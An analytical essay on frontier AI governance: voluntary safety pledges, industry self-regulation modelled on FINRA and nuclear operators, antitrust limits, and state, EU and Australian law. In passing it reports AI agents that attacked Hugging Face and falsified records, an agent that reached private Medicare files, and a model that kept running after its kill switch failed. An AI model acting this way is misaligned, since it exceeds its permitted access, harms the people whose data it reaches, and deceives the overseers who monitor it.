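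Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the original schedule and of why it changed. They also disagree about how much credit a market leader deserves for slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written before the delay, Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. According to the thezvi blog, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

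Amodei has given a rough indication of how much competition matters. He wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Without such a law, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days. His view of the danger is the same in both cases, but the wait is only about a sixth to a quarter as long when rivals don't have to wait too.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

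Chemical companies made voluntary promises long before AI companies did. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade associations launched Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety and pollution. The American association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association didn't punish those that fell behind.

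Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in a 2000 study. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could compare members with similar firms outside the association. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. Membership was a poor guide to how fast a company would clean up, but the result doesn't show that the programme made any company dirtier, since firms with worse records may have had more reason to join. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

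Nuclear operators set up a much tougher system. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened the whole industry, and that December the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives hear one another's, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up the institute and can shut a plant down.

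Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how much the regulator mattered. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president told the utility's board that its management was at fault only after the closure, and the top executives soon left. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the following decades, but the commission also tightened its own oversight in that period, so the fall can't be attributed to the institute alone.

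| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | American nuclear operators | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach | The company, plus anyone who reads the emissions data | Engineers from other plants and government inspectors | Embedded evaluators at two developers, within limits agreed with those developers |
| Who can punish it | Nobody in the programme | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Customers, staff, journalists and, for some duties, new laws |
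| What rivals gain when a company slows down | Sales | Very little | Customers, staff and a technical lead |

Competition is the main reason to doubt that AI developers could copy the nuclear institute by themselves. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, and regulators usually let them recover safety costs from their customers. When a utility closed a reactor for repairs, neighboring utilities didn't gain its customers. An AI developer that stops for a month can lose business within days, so an inspector and an insurer would have to be much stricter to have the same effect, or a rule would have to bind all developers at once.

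Until there is such a rule, developers will most reliably keep promises that demand little of them, are specific, and are visible to someone they don't control. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be one. If METR's staff inside the company can see when researchers start using a new model, they can say publicly whether the company waited the full 14 days. A promise to advance no faster than safety allows is much harder to check, because the industry has no agreed measure of speed. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Rivals could use such a figure to see whether the others were slowing down, as long as someone other than the developer measured it.

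## Industry bodies that would police their own members

An industry body with real powers over its members could do that measuring. The Frontier Model Forum has no such powers, since members lose nothing by ignoring its advice. A self-regulatory organisation writes binding rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break the rules, normally under a public agency's supervision.

These powers give members more reason to comply. Inspection makes a breach more likely to be discovered, and sanctions increase the loss from it. Binding rules reduce the disadvantage of keeping a promise, provided that rivals have to belong too. In the invented example, a developer with evaluators in the building waited for outside biologists only as long as its rival did, so a rule that bound both would keep both waiting. Public oversight matters because members who write their own rules may write weak ones,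 and even perfect compliance with weak rules achieves very little.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

AI developers cite FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit funded mostly by fees from the American brokerage firms it regulates, but its power comes from Congress. A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, and write rules for their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association absorbed the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms.

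Almost any firm that trades securities with the American public has to join FINRA, so a broker who finds the rules too strict can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA's examiners visit firms and can demand records and testimony. Anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel firms, and expulsion normally ends a firm's business.

The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA submits its rule changes to the agency, which can reject them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court barred FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully put a firm out of business without prior government review.

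Even with all these powers, FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history. His brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades, and he had held senior posts at the predecessor. Examiners visited his firm repeatedly without discovering that his investment business was a sham. The SEC's examiners missed it too, so a government inspector would not necessarily have done better.

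### What is known about the Standards Authority

AI developers first looked to the government for this kind of oversight. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 that would have strengthened CAISI, the government's testing centre, and replaced state AI laws with a federal version. President Trump had just signed an executive order on advanced AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. A separate draft order, linked to plans for a public-private regulator, stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it couldn't win enough support inside the administration.

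In July, when he still ran Google's AI work, Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top engineers and a lot of computing power. FINRA's members fund it too, so industry money alone doesn't make a regulator weak. But brokers must pay FINRA to keep their right to trade, and developers could stop paying a voluntary body without a similar penalty.

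OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Dario Amodei called for co-ordination on 12 September. All further details, including the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information later that month, and The Next Web did not independently verify their account. No launch had been reported by 4 December 2026, but the companies' target was early 2027.

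According to 李, sources said the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which would be useful because many of them are vague.

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted the Authority to supplement its work. Outsiders would have trouble judging what the Authority needed to add, because the White House had refused to publish the evaluation framework it reviewed with developers in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had objected on X to "secret, voluntary rules".

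The group had also discussed candidates for the top jobs, though the sources said it hadn't contacted all of them. They included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She has clear expertise, but METR would presumably want the Authority's accreditation, which would give her a conflict of interest. Accenture would have a conflict too, because Anthropic hired it as an evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts the payment at $1 billion over five years. An accreditation rule that let a company audit such a large customer would have little value.

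| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress and registration with the SEC | None; the three companies plan to set it up themselves |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders |
| Rules | Binding, and subject to SEC review | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
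| Inspection | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Undecided whether it would test models itself |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not set out |
| Oversight | The SEC inspects it and can change its rules | No government oversight planned |

On this evidence, the Authority would be closer to a better-funded Frontier Model Forum with an accreditation service than to FINRA. Accreditation could still do some good without sanctions. For example, the Authority could require that accredited evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model, which SecureBio didn't get with GPT-6 Astra. But a developer could leave the Authority, or stay and decline a particular test. Anthropic has already declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time a developer had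 done this with a major model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the same point about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that American regulators station inside banks. Bankers listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. The three founders can't give themselves that power over Meta or a Chinese developer, and only a legislature can make membership compulsory.

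### What companies signed in the meantime

Developers signed several weaker texts in autumn 2026. At the White House on 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They met officials again on 3 December to set dates, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for these internal controls, and its board "will aim" to have an independent committee meet to review compliance.

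These deadlines are the Accord's best feature, because anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor starts a month before the company has to have minimum standards. Each company also writes its own standards, so six auditors could check six companies against six different sets of rules. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

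Governments also signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn others early and shut systems down when something goes wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the text. A company may also try to shut down a system and fail. Fladgate reports that in an incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

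The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are the least demanding of these initiatives. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the ten principles. Companies helped to draft them and the BBC reported that they agreed to them, but none formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). One principle holds that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain genuinely human decisions. Another calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. The National quotes a third, under which developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could apply that sentence if it appeared in a statute, but as a principle with no reporting requirement, it has no effect on who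 pays after an accident.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in effect an open letter to the industry, proposed embedded evaluators, then co-ordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally co-ordination with China, in four levels that run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed it on social media within hours, but their endorsements didn't commit them to a date or a number.

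A limit on the pace of development would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. This objection is much stronger for an agreement between countries than for one between American companies, since an evaluator inside the building can see what the computers are doing.

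The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. A shared inspector would help most in the outcome where both players would like to pause but each fears that the other will carry on. In another outcome, both prefer to race whatever the other does, so an inspector could only monitor the race.

| Text | Who signed or backed it | What they promise | Who checks | Penalty |
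|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board review | An auditor the company hires and its own board | None in law |
| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutting systems down | Independent testers for some models; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
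| Dumfries House Principles | No formal signatories; companies helped draft them | Safe, honest and transparent AI under human control | Nobody | None |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei wrote it; Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it | Evaluators inside companies, then co-ordination on pace | Evaluators, so far at Anthropic and OpenAI | Bad publicity |

Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a contract to test each other's models for weaknesses. Unlike the four texts in the table, it would be legally binding. Each company would get access only to the other's commercial models, so the tests wouldn't have covered the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

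By the end of November, developers were also saying that voluntary promises were not enough. Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that the public would be at risk if even one company abandoned its commitments, InfoCom reported. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. In a memo the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans and said developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

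### When rivals may agree

Competition law complicates any agreement between developers, which is partly why the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year on its information-sharing agreement. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. An agreement between competitors simply to produce less is in this group. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

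Suppose six developers agree to test how much each new model helps novices with pathogens, using the same method, and to publish the results. They still compete on price, quality and release dates, and customers learn more about what they are buying. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason and could easily uphold the agreement. But if the six agree not to train any model above a certain size for a year, a court could call that an output restriction. Holland & Knight considers a promise to slow down collectively much riskier than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

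Amodei's idea of capability checkpoints falls between these cases. Under such a rule, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would need safety certificates before its developer went any further. The rule is formally a safety standard, but if no developer can meet it, it works as a pause, and a plaintiff would say the companies knew this when they wrote it.

A safety motive may not protect an industry body from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. A developer who argues in court that racing makes AI dangerous is making a similar argument.

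Companies can also use safety standards as a pretext for excluding rivals. In 1980 the steel industry recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that a steel producer could be liable even though the association wrote the code. A standards authority therefore needs balanced voting and objective criteria, because a court may later examine how it reached its decisions.

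Government supervision reduces the legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him a reason. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions, because the SEC had authority over the rates and used it. A Standards Authority with no federal agency behind it would resemble the exchange in the 1963 case. By going ahead without the government, the companies therefore give up legal protection as well as enforcement power.

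Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay, writing that some useful forms of co-ordination would need government support and mentioning "waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Fladgate describes the request as a narrow waiver for work on safety standards, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as covering joint limits on the pace of development. The wording Holland & Knight quotes supports Miller's reading, since it refers to co-ordination "that would be impactful for pacing".

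OpenAI's actions suggest that safety co-operation by itself needs no waiver. It has gone ahead with the standards body and the talks on mutual testing, both with Anthropic. The two companies' positions are compatible if the waiver is only for agreements on pace.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have similar doubts. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for exemptions "a ruse".

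Ferguson can't grant a full waiver, because the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private companies can all sue under competition law, and private plaintiffs can collect triple damages. The Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but that doesn't bind the others. Holland & Knight notes that existing federal exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. A real exemption would have to come from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of technology companies. Congress therefore seems unlikely to give the companies a waiver without also putting a federal agency in charge of whatever they agree.

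### The entrenchment charge

Smaller developers suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect their own lead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside two of those labs, so Gomez evidently doesn't object to safety commitments in principle.

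Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone. On this view, the evaluators cost Anthropic money but give it an advantage if they cost its rivals more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a similar argument about fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

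Defenders reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Exempting every small company would miss some of the models that are easiest to misuse. The rules could instead apply only to models above a capability threshold, which is roughly what the Authority's planners intend. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the Authority's first evaluations and be included later if their models became capable enough.

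That protects small developers for now. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, so smaller companies will keep reaching any fixed threshold. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would spare them, but would also exempt models as dangerous as the ones that prompted the rule. This tradeoff seems unavoidable, but a regulator can make compliance cheaper, for instance by paying for the pathogen tests out of fees charged in proportion to revenue. That would answer much of Sacks's complaint.

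Outsiders cannot establish the large companies' motives, since a sincere company and a cynical one would both ask for the same audits. Some of their proposals fit poorly with the charge that they are seeking rules that favor them. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, which would burden a leader more than a company two years behind, whose models might not trigger the rule at all. Audits and accreditation fit the charge much better, and the Authority would take on these functions first.

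Finance has a better answer to Gomez's question about who gets to take part. FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones, and some of the industry seats are reserved for small firms. The people reported so far as the Authority's leaders are former officials, researchers and an investor, and none of them runs a smaller AI developer.

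## How voluntary practice becomes law

A smaller developer with no seat on an industry body can still be bound by what that body wrote, because legislators and judges borrow from voluntary texts. A statute can require every large developer to do what the leading ones already do, or give legal effect to a voluntary code. Legislators can refer to technical standards instead of writing the details themselves. Courts can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, and regulators can rely on private auditors.

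### California orders everyone to do what the leaders do

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first such law in the United States. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year. A group of experts he convened then recommended transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, their report "perhaps gave the green light" to Senator Scott Wiener to try again.

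Legislators openly built on company practice in California's SB 53. In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law covers developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

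The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change. A company that ignored its own rules used to risk embarrassment, but now California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. In the invented example of the developer that skipped its biological tests to avoid losing $60 million in sales, a $1 million fine at the same 10% chance of discovery raises the expected loss from $20 million to $20.1 million, so the developer would still skip the tests.

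SB 53 could do more by making violations easier to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee who told outside evaluators, such as METR's embedded staff, about a problem would get no protection from this part of the law. That is a serious gap now that evaluators depend on such conversations.

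A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law didn't forbid that. The law may encourage vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier for the Attorney General to enforce.

### New York starts stricter and ends up close to California

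New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

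The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) adds that they lowered the penalties and replaced a test based on training costs with California's $500 million revenue test. One change made the law stricter by lowering the threshold for critical harm from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, as in California.

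New York's law also kept some provisions that California's law lacks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, can write further rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the office will use that power.

### The EU Code has a statute behind it

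The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and called for a code of practice to fill in the details for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties have applied to all providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act until the EU has a formal technical standard. A provider that hasn't signed must defend its own method as an "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission decides whether it is good enough. This applies to Meta for all its duties and to xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission has also warned that providers outside the Code may get more requests for information.

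The Commission couldn't punish anyone under these provisions during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider commitments under the Code when setting the fine.

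For a company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion. If the developer in the invented example expected the maximum fine, its expected loss from skipping the tests would be $140 million even with a 10% chance of discovery, so it would wait for the tests. Real fines may well be far below the maximum.

Australia uses a different version of this route for online harms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021. Industry bodies draft the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner registers a code only if it gives the public adequate protection. In 2023 the Commissioner rejected two codes and later wrote binding standards in their place, a possibility that gives companies a reason to draft adequate codes themselves. The Commissioner also sent back the search engine code because it didn't deal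 with the generative AI that search companies were adding.

### What happened to the frameworks on the way

| Element | Companies' own practice | California's SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had done so by November 2025 | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Signatories give it to the Commission's AI Office, and publish a summary where managing the risk requires it |
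| Capability thresholds | Each company sets its own, if it has any | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, in measurable terms |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | Companies promised this at Seoul, and several have since weakened it | No such duty | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| Outside assessment | Optional | Companies describe their approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | Required, with narrow exceptions |
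| Incident reports | Six developers warn one another privately | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Publication became a legal duty, but the most demanding promise, to stop, remained only in Europe. The Code's drafters could retain it partly because the AI Act already required providers to mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they liked the Code.

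Amendments removed most near misses from California's law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that they had narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in to California on the basis of harm, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. One other category might have applied, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of the agents did falsify records, but whether the incident met the other conditions is open to dispute.

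SB 53 does cover dangers that arise inside a company. Large developers have to assess the risks from their own internal use of models and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Legislators wrote this requirement before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether they contain useful warnings.

### How biological risk became a legal definition

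The Frontier Model Forum's biological threshold compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available elsewhere. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or by evading control.

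The statute's definition drops the reference to novices and depends on the quality of the help and the size of the harm, whoever receives the help. A model that helps a trained virologist build a weapon therefore counts, which makes the statute broader than the industry's consensus on this point.

The comparison with other resources remains as an exemption. A developer isn't responsible for the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Because of that wording, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, which closes off one form of the risk creep that the Forum worried about. The exemption also covers only information, so it may not protect a developer whose model works out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

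The statute specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely it must be for the risk to count as "material". Forecasters disagree about how likely such harm is, and no one has a reliable estimate of how much a particular model adds to the chance of an epidemic. The developer sets its own thresholds and makes the first judgement, which a court might review only years later.

### Technical standards and reasonable care

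The steel industry packed the fire-safety association's 1980 meeting for the vote on plastic pipes because the association publishes the National Electrical Code, which states and cities adopt as law. When laws refer to a standard, legislators don't have to write engineering rules themselves, but whoever controls the standard gains power.

SB 53 makes a weak reference of this kind by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The Forum's reports are obvious candidates for the last category, though its own members can ignore them. Texas gives companies more reason to follow a standard. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework,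 such as the voluntary one from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI.

Courts can use common practice to judge reasonable care without any statute. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the two tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an industry's usual practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

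Suppose the victims of a biological attack sue the developer whose chatbot helped the attacker. If the other developers all ran a second model that blocks dangerous answers and this one didn't, the victims can use the others' practice as evidence of negligence. If no developer ran one, the company can cite that in its defense, but a court following Hand's reasoning could still rule against it. Published best practice therefore helps victims as well as companies. Lawsuits are slow, though, and victims must prove that the model contributed to the harm, which would be very hard after an epidemic.

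### Private auditors with public powers

Regulators already rely on private auditors in finance and, in Europe, for medical devices. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a private German body, certified its quality system. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An AI auditor who checks documents on an agreed date could miss similar fraud.

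The first version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. The Attorney General could also withdraw the designation. A developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. This would give developers a financial reason to submit to checks, which most voluntary schemes don't. But if the certifier had been careless, the injured person would bear the cost. Certifiers that compete for developers' fees would also be tempted to be lenient, and the scheme would rely on the Attorney General to catch them.

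As drafted, AB 1405, a 2025 bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires, starting in January 2027. It would also let the public report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is much less demanding than the accreditation that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it would tell the state who the auditors are. The enrolment requirement would apply only where another law requires an audit. SB 53 doesn't require one, so a developer can comply with that law by disclosing that no outsider took part.

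### Congress

Congress had passed no comparable frontier AI law by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in Energy Department evaluations. Other federal proposals would override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill, but OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint again proposed a federal replacement for state laws.

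That would matter a lot in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal version of SB 53 would extend its duties nationwide but could also stop states from going further, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using it as the national standard. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

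### Australia, where an incident came first

Australia had relied on voluntary texts, including ethics principles in 2019 and a safety standard in 2024. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails and, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, ruled out a standalone AI act.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal run by the Australian government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had been collecting public health data and reached private files containing general Medicare data. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox. Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident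 "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. The same day it proposed six duties for frontier developers: keep models secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a public body, would carry out the evaluations. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. A court would have to decide what is reasonable, and it would probably start by looking at what other developers do.

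Albanese had already turned towards legislation in a speech on 15 July (White & Case, *Australian AI Update*, 2026), two months before his government learned of the breach. But the mandatory standards he announced then were mainly about data centres. The breach seems to have changed what the planned law would cover, and it made developers' safety practices urgent.

A parliamentary committee then issued 46 recommendations in late November. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised only in September. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident report to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. NASA's reporting system offers pilots similar protection. None of this is law yet. ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital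 Duty of Care law* (2026) cites a report that the government will release draft laws early in 2027, and Piper Alderman notes that it hasn't defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident.

### Does voluntary work prepare law or weaken it?

Supporters of voluntary work can point to how quickly legislators used it. California had a law within about two years of the first frameworks, and the Australian government proposed its six duties about two months after it learned of the breach. Developers had already tried versions of most of those duties. Inventing frameworks and embedded evaluators from nothing would have taken legislators longer and probably led to more mistakes.

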